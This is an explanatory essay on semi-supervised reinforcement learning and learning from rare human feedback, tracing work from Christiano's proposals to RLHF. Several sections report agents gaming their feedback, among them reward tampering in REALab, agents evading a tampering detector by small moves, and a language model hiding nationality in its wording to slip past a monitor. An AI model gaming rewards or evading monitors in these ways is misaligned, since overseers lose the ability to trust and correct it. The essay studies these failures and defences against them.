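One remedy, which Christiano later suggested, is to take extra samples of high-stakes decisions during training and scale down their rewards to compensate. For the corrected reward, this means reviewing important decisions more often and dividing each decision's correction by its own review rate. The average stays right as long as no rate is zero.

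Suppose a program flags one decision in a thousand as risky, and people review 10% of the flagged decisions and 0.001% of the rest. They then review about 11 decisions per 100,000 instead of one. If half of the 1,000 bad purchases are flagged, the reviewers should see about 50 of them. If none are flagged, the chance of seeing any is still about 1%. So the builders need a way to find the decisions the agent is most likely to get wrong, including those that seem ordinary.

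Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors* poses this as an open theoretical question. A very good predictor is given 100,000 questions a day and predicts how a human would answer each one. A person has time to answer exactly one of them. A day is bad if any of the predictions is unacceptable, and the aim is to choose the person's question each day to minimize the number of bad days. Christiano wanted to know whether the predictor could help choose the question.

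Choosing questions at random works very badly. If the predictor gets one question wrong each day, a person who picks questions at random will take 100,000 days on average, or about 274 years, to find an error, and the errors will continue throughout. If the person could identify the doubtful question, one answer might be enough. For example, the predictor might assign equal probability to the correct model of the world and a false one that disagrees with it only on a few carefully chosen questions. An answer to any of those questions would rule out the false model.

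*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* responds with a method for several predictors, at least one of which is good. The system uses their prediction when they agree and asks a human when they don't. A bad predictor can then do harm only by disagreeing with the good one, which brings in the human and exposes the error. Ideally, the number of questions would grow only slightly faster than the number of predictors. But the predictors can disagree when the system can't wait for the human's answer.

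This is a form of the "knows what it knows" learning that Taylor and colleagues discuss, and it has the same limitation. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* reports that guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or simple linear predictors.

People can't compare the answers of separate experts inside an opaque predictor. The predictor may give each of two answers a probability of 50% because it is split between two models of the world, or because it predicts with certainty that the human would be undecided. Asking the human would settle a lot in the first case and nothing in the second. To choose well when to ask, the builders need to know why the predictor is uncertain, but its output is the same in both cases.

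### Can it compete with ordinary reinforcement learning?

Even if a low label rate is safe, developers may not accept it if it makes the agent slower or weaker. In slides from 2017, Christiano argued that an aligned system should be nearly as efficient as its unaligned equivalent, because otherwise developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. His earlier target was a modest additive overhead, meaning one that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task or the ability of the AI.

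Christiano expected the number of labels an agent needs to depend only on how much there is to learn about people's preferences beyond the task itself. If 1,000 labels are enough to teach an agent what people want, the label rate is 0.1% for a task that takes a million episodes to learn and 0.0001% for one that takes a billion. If the rate had to stay at 0.1%, the harder task would need a million labels.

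Kong and Yang's later proof supports part of this, but the number of questions still depends on how complex the reward function is, and nobody knows how complex people's preferences are. Christiano thought ε could be very small if A − R was easy to learn, but said he had no idea how to express this rigorously.

He also argued that an inefficient aligned system would be enough to train an efficient one. Suppose the only trustworthy system needs ten times the resources of its rivals to make each decision. Developers could use it to oversee the training of a faster agent. If it evaluates 1% of that agent's decisions, training takes about 10% more resources, and the finished agent runs at full speed.

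In a later online discussion, a reader asked Christiano why an expensive overseer wouldn't make his agents uncompetitive. He replied that the overseer could be expensive if it evaluated the agent rarely enough. As in ALBA, an overseer ten times as expensive to run as the agent should evaluate it less than a tenth of the time. He added that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether.

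The reader then asked whether he expected semi-supervised reinforcement learning to compete with the ordinary kind, and raised a problem separate from the difficulty of obtaining labels. An agent with a simple reward can work out that reward accurately and search for actions that score well, but an agent with a complicated overseer has to estimate the overseer's judgement of every action it considers. Each estimate takes more computation, so the agent can consider fewer actions and has less capacity left for learning which ones are worth considering. Another commenter worried that a few evaluations might not contain enough information to identify the true reward.

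A rough calculation shows how much the first difficulty could matter. Suppose the values of possible actions follow a bell curve, and an agent with a simple reward can check 1,000 actions in the time an approval-trained agent takes to check 100. On average, the best of 1,000 actions is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 is 2.5 above, so the approval-trained agent gains about a fifth less over an average action.

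But the faster agent picks the action with the best simple reward, which may not be the action people want. If the correlation between the simple reward and the true one is ρ, its choice earns an average true reward of only 3.2ρ. The slower agent does better whenever ρ is below about 0.77, assuming it predicts approval almost perfectly. It does worse on a task such as winning at chess, where the simple reward is exactly right, but could easily do better on one such as cleaning an office without throwing away anyone's phone.

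This comparison scores both agents by what people want, but a developer may use a different measure. A trading firm that cares only about this quarter's profit has a simple reward that captures its whole goal, and would consider any effort spent predicting people's approval wasted.

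## Would the agent stop gaming its cheap feedback?

If an office robot's reward is a button that users press when they are pleased, the robot has a reason to get the button pressed any way it can. It could clean the office, hide the mess or press the button itself. Amodei and colleagues call the last two reward hacking, and warn that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop.

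In the 2016 proposal, a user's button press is only evidence of what a detailed review would find. Tricking the user into pressing the button doesn't improve the work, so it doesn't raise the robot's score. It also makes the presses less informative. Suppose half of the robot's rounds are good, and the user presses the button after 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A press then raises the probability that a round was good from 50% to 90%. If the user always presses because the robot hides every mess it fails to clean, a press leaves the probability at 50%.

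Amodei and colleagues apply this reasoning to a robot that sweeps a mess under the rug. They expect the robot to avoid doing this, because the user's pleased reaction would no longer match the true reward. They add that the agent may even have an incentive to communicate openly, because it benefits from as much cheap feedback as it can get.

The earlier example of the unidentified box, which the robot set aside for a reward of 0, shows how this could work. If the robot could ask a user who knew the answer, it would bin the box only in the 90% of cases where it was rubbish, for an expected reward of 0.9. The user has to understand the question, so the robot does better if it mentions that the box was under somebody's desk. If the robot described the box so misleadingly that every user answered "bin it", it would learn nothing from the answer and the expected reward would fall back to 0.

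The incentive to learn from reviewers applies only to what the agent doesn't already know. A robot that has just broken a vase can predict how a reviewer would rate the damage, so it learns nothing by pointing it out. If reviewers sometimes overlook broken vases, the robot scores higher by staying silent. The incentive also requires the agent to value information that will be useful later. Many training algorithms adjust the policy according to the rewards within each episode, so they give a question no credit for improving the next episode.

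### What the argument depends on

The agent must be unable to manipulate the true evaluation. If the robot can fool the reviewer as easily as the user, the review will match the button press and hiding the mess will get full marks. Making the button worthless in itself doesn't remove the incentive for reward tampering (changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task), because the review then becomes the more valuable target.

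The agent must also be unable to tell which episodes will get labels. Counterfactual oversight ensures this by selecting episodes at random after they end, but active labelling does not, because the agent chooses which episodes to have labelled. Suppose the robot trains on predicted rewards in unlabelled rounds, and the predictor still gives a hidden mess a reward of 1. A review would replace that 1 with a 0, so training favours hiding the mess and not asking for a review. An ideal agent would avoid this because it maximises the true reward in every round, but an ordinary algorithm maximises whatever reward it receives.

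The labelled rounds have to include cases where the proxy fails, or no label will contradict the rule that a button press means good work. The predictor also needs a record of the robot's actions. Suppose the user presses the button after each of 100 labelled rounds, but the robot cleaned properly in 90 and hid a mess under the rug in the other ten. A predictor given only the presses values each one at 0.9, so the robot earns 0.9 for hiding a mess in every unlabelled round. A predictor that also has the robot's actions can learn that a press after hiding a mess is worth 0.

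The Atari experiment would test the argument under favourable conditions, because the agent can alter the displayed score but not the real one, and researchers can choose the labelled episodes at random. An agent that treats the display as its reward should alter it in every episode, while one that treats it as evidence of the real score should stop once labelled episodes show that the real score hasn't changed. Altering the display would only make the real score harder to estimate. If the agent stopped, the result would support the argument about incentives, but an agent may find it much easier to influence a human reviewer than to change a number in a simulator's memory.

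### When the observed reward can be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied these conditions mathematically. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent's environment, and give every state s two rewards. The agent is judged on the true reward $\dot R(s)$, but it sees only the observed reward

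$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

where $C_s$, the corruption function, determines how the observation in that state differs from the truth. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor. The observed reward there is 1, the maximum, whatever the true reward is.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for someone who knew the truth. The paper's first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible regret.

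The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 per timestep. Suppose that over 100 timesteps the best policy earns 90 and the worst earns 10. An agent that earns 90 in one world earns only 10 in the other, where 90 was also possible. It minimizes its worst-case regret by earning 50 in each world, for a regret of 40, half the maximum of 80.

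For the house robot, avoiding the shower is therefore no safer than standing in it, because the reward for baking cakes instead might be the corrupt one. The robot needs more information about which rewards to trust.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by limiting corruption to a few states. They also let the agent move anywhere and stay there, and make high true rewards common among the states that might be corrupt. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, as the button argument recommends. In the worst case, both have an average regret per timestep of

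$$1-\frac{1}{n}$$

where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states the regret is 0.9, when the most an agent could lose is 1. After visiting every state, the evidence-based agent settles on the one that looks best. But the same observations fit another world, where that state has the lowest true reward and a different one has the highest, and no later observation can tell the agent which world it is in.

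This is a worst case, and an agent with accurate beliefs about where corruption is likely could do much better. But the worst case still undermines the simplest version of the button argument, because treating button presses as evidence protects the agent only if it has something else to check them against.

The same dispute had arisen over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward by watching a human act. Everitt and colleagues report that some researchers thought such an agent would have no incentive to corrupt its evidence, while others thought it as vulnerable as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. They give a counterexample to the first view, in which the agent consistently misreads the human's actions in one of two states. This suggests to the agent that the human prefers that state, and nothing it learns from the other state could contradict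 this, so it stays in the state where it misreads the human.

### Checking a reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if a state inflates its own reward, the agent gets no feedback that contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. One of their examples is a version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which a person occasionally evaluates some situation carefully. While the robot is in the kitchen, for instance, the person could evaluate the state of standing in the shower.

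They assume that at most q states give false reports, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent can then learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from either:

- at least one state that it knows to be safe; or
- more than 2q states, since the false reports are then in the minority.

If every state meets one of these conditions, the average regret of the evidence-based agent falls to zero over time.

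In a small example with the cleaning robot, one office is tidy and deserves a reward of 1, and another has a mess under the rug and deserves 0. The robot knows that at most one place gives false reports. Each pair in the table lists the tidy office's reward first, then the other office's.

| What the robot can observe | Reports | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reward of the office it is in | Tidy office: (1, ?); hidden mess: (?, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
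| Both rewards from both offices | Tidy office: (1, 0); hidden mess: (1, 1) | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Both rewards from both offices and a lab | Tidy office: (1, 0); hidden mess: (1, 1); lab: (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With ordinary feedback, the robot can rule out only (0, 0), because that would require both offices to be giving false reports. If each office reports on both, the robot can tell that one office is wrong but not which. The lab's report then breaks the tie, two to one. If the robot knew in advance that the lab was reliable, the lab's report alone would be enough.

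Everitt and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised reinforcement learning can meet the conditions under fairly realistic assumptions, because the agent could get its evaluations when it is "back in the lab". But the 2016 definition doesn't guarantee this, because the true reward is for the episode the agent has just been through. If the reviewer walks around an office that the robot has rearranged, the label comes from the situation being evaluated, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Making the labels rare doesn't change that. To evaluate the episode, the reviewer needs a method that the robot couldn't have affected.

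A recording that the reviewer watches in the lab would help only if the robot hadn't turned its camera away from the rug. The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues list as open questions what happens when that information is corrupt, or when the agent can influence the corruption. They also suggest analysing an evaluator's systematic mistakes under different assumptions.

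For agents that can't get separate evaluations, they suggest pursuing the observed reward less aggressively. A quantilising agent picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above some threshold. They tested this in a simulated grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and four good tiles worth 0.9 each. An ordinary agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Quantilising agents averaged true rewards of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, the quantilising agents averaged 0.05 to 0.38, because random choice works well only when good options outnumber corrupt ones.

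### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, dropped the assumption that some feedback is out of the agent's reach. Their agents learn from a supervisor's ratings of single actions, as approval-directed agents do. A single step of the simpler of their two algorithms goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the state s.
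2. It draws an action a from its policy, and separately draws a second action k, the query, from the same policy.
3. It carries out a and asks the supervisor to rate k.
4. It receives the rating of k, which a may have corrupted.
5. It makes k more or less likely in future according to the rating, and doesn't use the rating to adjust a.

Counterfactual oversight randomises which decisions are reviewed, while decoupled approval makes the rated action independent of the action that might corrupt the rating.

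Suppose the agent can either work or press a button that adds 10 to its next rating. Working deserves a rating of 1 and pressing deserves 0, and the agent currently does each half the time. If it received ratings of its own actions, work would get 1 and pressing would get 10, so it would learn to press. With decoupled approval, the button adds 10 to a random half of the ratings, regardless of which action they concern. Ratings of work then average 1 + 5 = 6 and ratings of pressing average 0 + 5 = 5, which preserves the correct difference of 1 in favor of work.

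The guarantee covers corruption that adds the same amount to every rating in a given state. If δ(s, k) is the honest rating and c is the amount added, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the change to the policy that makes k more likely. Its average is zero when k is sampled from the policy, and c doesn't depend on k, so the corruption cancels out.

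The noise cancels only on average, which matters if labels are scarce. In the example, an agent with honest and consistent ratings would need only two, one for each action, to find the true difference of 1. The random 10 gives the ratings a standard deviation of 5, so the agent would need about 400, 200 for each action, before that difference was twice its standard error.

### Apples and movable blocks

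Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the rating and the agent can push the blocks. The task is to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then open a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the rating the agent saw ever differed from the real one by more than 10.

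| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
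| Ordinary, with rewards the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while a policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The agent in the last row had no reason to tamper, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. The best decoupled agent had the same rate.

Using approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the improvement. An approval-trained agent considers only the rating of its next action, so it has no reason to go looking for the blocks. It still tampered when it came across them on the way to the apples. In the policy-gradient version, decoupling cut this remaining tampering from 18% to 6%, a much larger change than the variation between runs, which was under three percentage points. The difference in score, 13.4 against 13.7, is too small to mean much.

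The tampering detector was a separate neural network. Uesato and colleagues found that it caught nearly all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that was penalised for detected tampering during training learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

This is good evidence that decoupling works when its assumptions hold. However, the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and the agents received them throughout about 100 million timesteps. The experiment therefore tested corrupted feedback with a supervisor that was accurate and always available. Uesato and colleagues name semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a promising way to reduce the number of ratings, but they didn't combine it with decoupling. Human supervisors may also find it harder to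 rate an action that the agent didn't take, because they can't see what would have happened.

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise their own ratings. Suppose that hiding a mess deserves a rating of 0 and cleaning it deserves 1, but whenever the robot hides a mess, it also persuades the supervisor to rate hiding at 10. If the robot hides messes with probability p, the supervisor's ratings of hiding average 10p, so cleaning is rated higher only while p is below 10%. A robot that starts below that threshold would learn to hide messes less often, while one that starts by hiding them half the time would learn to hide them always. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could still hold when such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to later work.

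### Gaming that takes several steps

Trained language models also game the feedback they receive. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites demonstrations that range from flattering users to tampering with rewards. Its main concern is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. For example, a robot might move the rug to a convenient place and later sweep dirt under it. A supervisor who rated the first step alone might see nothing wrong.

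Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. At each step i, the agent chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Later rewards never count towards earlier actions. The robot gets credit for moving the rug only if the overseer expects that to help with the cleaning, however pleased the user is an hour later. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a way to formalise and test an idea similar to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

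"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control them all. A MONA agent can still gain by influencing the current rating, for instance by convincing the overseer that a bad action will turn out well.

In their experiments, the MONA agents and the ordinary agents received the same rewards, but only the ordinary agents were trained to take later rewards into account. In the first task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for correct tests and for passing them. The ordinary agent learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. It got more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

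In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change.

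The monitor may have mattered less than this suggests. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its wording. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

### Approval that depends on results

MONA stopped working when approval depended on what happened next. Farquhar and colleagues rated each rewritten loan application by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and scoring its decision. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy responded to the tone. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer before its outcome is known.

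This complicates the case for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, because its true reward usually depends on results. A reviewer who spends three hours in the office after the robot has finished is judging with hindsight. That helps if the reviewer lifts the rug and finds a problem that a supervisor rating the plan in advance might have missed. But if the robot makes the office look good in a way that no reviewer can detect, rewarding the result reinforces every step that led to it. MONA rewards the robot for such a plan only if the overseer already sees the point of each step. Its success therefore supports Christiano's earlier idea of rating actions more than the later idea of inspecting finished work.

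Rating steps in advance keeps an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, just as an approval-directed chess program passes over a brilliant move if its overseer can't see why it's good. Advance ratings also don't prevent gaming that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that returns the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would try better monitoring first. They propose it for more capable systems, whose tricks people might not detect.

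The MONA researchers' third task was a simulated grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera's view can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed data that the researchers had released for this task. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%. Heath did not retrain the agents, so this is a check of the published data, not an independent replication.

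The MONA agent had exact approval ratings, which a real overseer couldn't supply. Heath also tried ratings from two predictors, one for the probability that the agent was doing the intended task and one for the probability that it was cheating. This is closer to semi-supervised reinforcement learning, because the predictors learned from a limited number of examples (512 in the best run). The agent in that run never cheated, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 timesteps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Because the agent seldom got even one box into the hole, it had little opportunity to learn to cheat with two.

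## What happened when researchers tried it?

The first experiments described as semi-supervised reinforcement learning appeared in December 2016, seven months after Christiano's essay, but they addressed a different problem. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, credited the essay and Amodei and colleagues with the idea but used their own definition, in which the designer can measure the reward in some environments but not in others. For a self-driving car, the reward might be measurable on a few closed courses but not on public roads.

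### Reward in some places and not in others

Every environment $\mathcal{M}$ comes from one distribution $p(\mathcal{M})$ and has the same reward function R. The aim is the policy π with the highest average score across the whole distribution:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+r_1+\dots+r_H\big]$$

Here H is the last timestep, and the average covers both the choice of environment and the policy's runs in it. As in the 2016 proposal, the score includes situations in which the agent can't see its reward. But the agent may practise in the labelled environments without limit and see every reward there, so labelled episodes can be plentiful even though labelled environments are scarce. Random review would eventually catch a mistake that the cleaning robot made only in the kitchen, but under this definition nobody reviews its work in an unlabelled kitchen.

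The method of Finn and colleagues, called semi-supervised skill generalization or S3G, uses the agent's own successes as examples to copy:

1. Train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning in the labelled environments.
2. Record that policy's runs there, to serve as demonstrations.
3. Let the agent make new attempts in the unlabelled environments.
4. Fit a reward function that rates the recorded runs above the new attempts.
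5. Adjust the policy to earn more of this fitted reward, and go back to step 3.

Step 4 resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. It assumes that the recorded runs follow the distribution

$$p(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\tilde R(\tau)}$$

where τ is a whole run, $\tilde R(\tau)$ is its total fitted reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A run worth one point more is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. To make the recorded runs likely, the program has to raise their fitted reward relative to everything else the agent has tried. The measured rewards play no part in this step. They matter only because they trained the policy that produced the demonstrations.

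Finn and colleagues compared S3G with two other agents. One trained only in the labelled environments, which amounts to the 2016 baseline of throwing unlabelled experience away. The other also had access to the true reward in the unlabelled environments. All the tasks ran in a physics simulator. The success rates in the table cover a range of conditions, including both the labelled and the unlabelled ones.

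| Task | Reward visible | Reward hidden | Labelled only | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point around an obstacle | Obstacle height 0.2 | Height 0.5 | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach a target with a two-part arm | Arm mass up to 70 | Up to 7,000 | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| The same, with a camera image of the target | Narrow range of targets | Wider range | 69% | 92% | 100% |
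| Make a cheetah-like robot jump a wall | Wall of 0.2 m | Wall of 0.5 m | 56% | 79% | 86% |

S3G beat the labelled-only agent by 14 to 23 percentage points, so the unlabelled experience helped, but the benefit depended heavily on how the agent used it. Finn and colleagues also trained a reward predictor on the labelled environments alone and used it to train a policy in the unlabelled ones. That policy succeeded 73% of the time at jumping the wall, but only 60% with the heavier arm and 29% with the taller obstacle. On those last two tasks, it did worse than the labelled-only agent. The reward predictor could be wrong outside the environments it was trained on, just as a line or curve fitted to three floors of a building could be wrong about a fourth.

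On the obstacle task, the agent with the true reward did worse than the one that never trained on tall obstacles, so the last column isn't an upper limit. Finn and colleagues explain that the true reward isn't always the easiest one to learn from in a limited number of attempts, and that a fitted reward may give better guidance. That is plausible, but it means we can't use the column to measure how much the missing rewards hurt performance. The averages for three of the tasks also come from only three random seeds, so the difference between 79% and 73% at jumping is weak evidence.

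These experiments provide little evidence about how rare labels can be. S3G used 250 labelled runs and 300 unlabelled ones on the obstacle task, 200 and 900 for the arm, 250 and 1,300 with the camera, and 600 and 1,400 for the jump. Labelled runs made up between 16% and 45% of each total, far above the rates of 1% or less that Christiano had in mind. The experiments do test whether an agent can apply what it learned about reward in changed surroundings. In one respect they were harder than the definition required. Under the definition, both sets of environments come from one distribution, but every wall was 0.2 metres high in the labelled runs and 0.5 metres high in the unlabelled ones. However, the agent didn't have to notice the change or ask for help, and on the obstacle task it couldn't observe the obstacle's height.

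### Two clips and a button

A test much closer to the original proposal followed in June 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017) trained agents that never saw a reward. Every so often, a person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, called a tie or answered "can't tell".

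Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised and received the reward that a neural network predicted for each timestep. The program picked pairs of clips from this practice and sent them to a person. The network learned from the person's choices, and its updated predictions became the agent's rewards. The network is the evaluator from *Efficient feedback*, trained on comparisons instead of scores.

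A comparison doesn't tell the network what either clip is worth, so Christiano and colleagues needed a rule that connects rewards to choices. If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}$$

A clip that is ahead by one point should be chosen 73% of the time, and one that is ahead by two points 88%. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other in a similar way. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made. People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so the program also assumes that 10% of choices are random, which lowers the 88% to 84%.

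The researchers took care to hide the reward from the agent. A simulated robot's episode normally ends when the robot falls over, so the episode's length reveals much of the reward, as it does in cart-pole. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from people. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score area. This makes the Atari setup the hardest of those that Amodei and colleagues had suggested, in which the score isn't on the screen and the agent asks about particular moments.

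On eight simulated robotics tasks, including a version of cart-pole, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The researchers also simulated comparisons with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these, agents did slightly better than with the true reward itself. Depending on the task, human comparisons were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, but they were much better on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. The instructions for that task told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be a more useful hint than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

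Atari was harder. Each of seven games got 5,500 human comparisons, and the results varied:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to training on the real score.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, simulated comparisons got there eventually but more slowly. With human comparisons, the Qbert agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.
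- In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved substantially but never caught up.
- In Enduro, a driving game, people did better than the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely manages to overtake another car, so it seldom earns a point, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

The curves for simulated comparisons average three to five runs, but each curve for human comparisons shows a single run, so small differences between the two could be due to chance. On two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback instead of a contractor.

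### How few labels was that?

Christiano and colleagues report that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. For Atari this is easy to check. A clip lasts 25 timesteps, so 5,500 comparisons of two clips each cover at most 275,000 timesteps. Training lasted 50 million, which gives

$$\frac{5{,}500\times2\times25}{50{,}000{,}000}=0.55\%$$

Even this overstates the feedback, because a person gave one answer for every 50 timesteps watched. An ordinary agent would have received all 50 million rewards.

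Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, at three to five seconds a comparison. The researchers estimated that a day's computing for an Atari game cost about $25, and that about five hours of labelling cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The two costs are similar, which is close to what Christiano's rule for the affordable label rate recommends. Halving the number of comparisons would now save $18 of the $61 total, and the researchers wrote that further gains in efficiency had already begun to bring diminishing returns.

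These figures depend on quick labelling. A contractor can see in four seconds whether a spaceship blew up. If each comparison needed a three-hour office inspection, 5,500 of them would take about eight years of full-time work. The result therefore supports using the 2016 proposal with quick judgements more than with the slow reviews that motivated it.

In a second set of experiments, nobody had written a reward function. In under an hour, the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300. These experiments overlap with the last stage of the 2016 experiments, where people supply the rewards for a complex task. They are also hard to score for the same reason, because the evidence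 that the robots succeeded is a set of videos.

### Choosing the questions

Active labelling had mixed results in the 2017 experiments. The program trained three reward predictors on different random samples of the comparisons. It then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those where the predictors' estimates of which clip a person would prefer differed most. When Christiano and colleagues chose pairs at random instead, performance fell on some tasks and rose on others.

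They call disagreement a crude approximation to how useful an answer would be, which is what the program ought to measure. Krueger and colleagues' chess opening illustrates the difference. Three predictors might disagree strongly about a clip of a robot twitching on its back, but if no sensible policy would leave the robot there, the answer can't improve any decision. A program that picks clips by disagreement may use many of its 700 questions on clips like that. Clips picked at random are at least typical of the agent's behaviour.

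The timing of questions mattered more consistently. In another variation, the program collected all its comparisons at the start of training. The predictor then learned only part of the true reward, and the agent exploited the part the predictor had missed. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same sequence of shots in endless volleys. This supports the argument in *Efficient feedback* that feedback on behaviour has to continue as the behaviour changes.

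The method did taper its questions, however. The Atari runs began with 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's play, and after T timesteps the labelling rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\times10^6}{T+5\times10^6}$$

so by 50 million timesteps it had fallen to about a eleventh of its starting value. That is a reasonable way to learn a game quickly. It is a poor way to catch a late mistake, and the choice by disagreement makes this worse, because a clip that all three predictors misjudge in the same way is unlikely to reach a person. Counterfactual oversight would have kept some random questions going for exactly this case.

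The 2017 work also lacks Christiano's correction for the predictor's errors, which requires the true reward of a labelled episode. A comparison of two clips doesn't supply that reward, so the agent uses the predictor's estimates uncorrected until more comparisons improve them. The 2017 results are strong evidence that an agent can learn from very few labels, at least in games and simulators, but they provide no evidence about the guarantees that Christiano had attached to random review.

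### Why the method outlived the name

Researchers now call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became a standard way to train language models. Christiano and colleagues didn't describe their problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, even though it fits the 2016 description well. The reasons the name faded have to be inferred, but the paper suggests several.

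The most important point is probably that a reward predictor fills in the missing rewards. Once the network has assigned a reward to every timestep, the task is, in the paper's words, "a traditional reinforcement learning problem", and engineers can use any algorithm that already works, without needing special methods that treat labelled and unlabelled episodes differently. The first of the four families of methods in the 2016 paper had turned out to be good enough on its own.

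Comparisons also work where there is no true reward to hide. There is no numerical measure of how good a backflip or a paragraph is, but most people can say which of two they prefer. The term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" had also become ambiguous, because Finn and colleagues had already used it for something else. Safety researchers kept using it for a while, including Uesato and colleagues in 2020.

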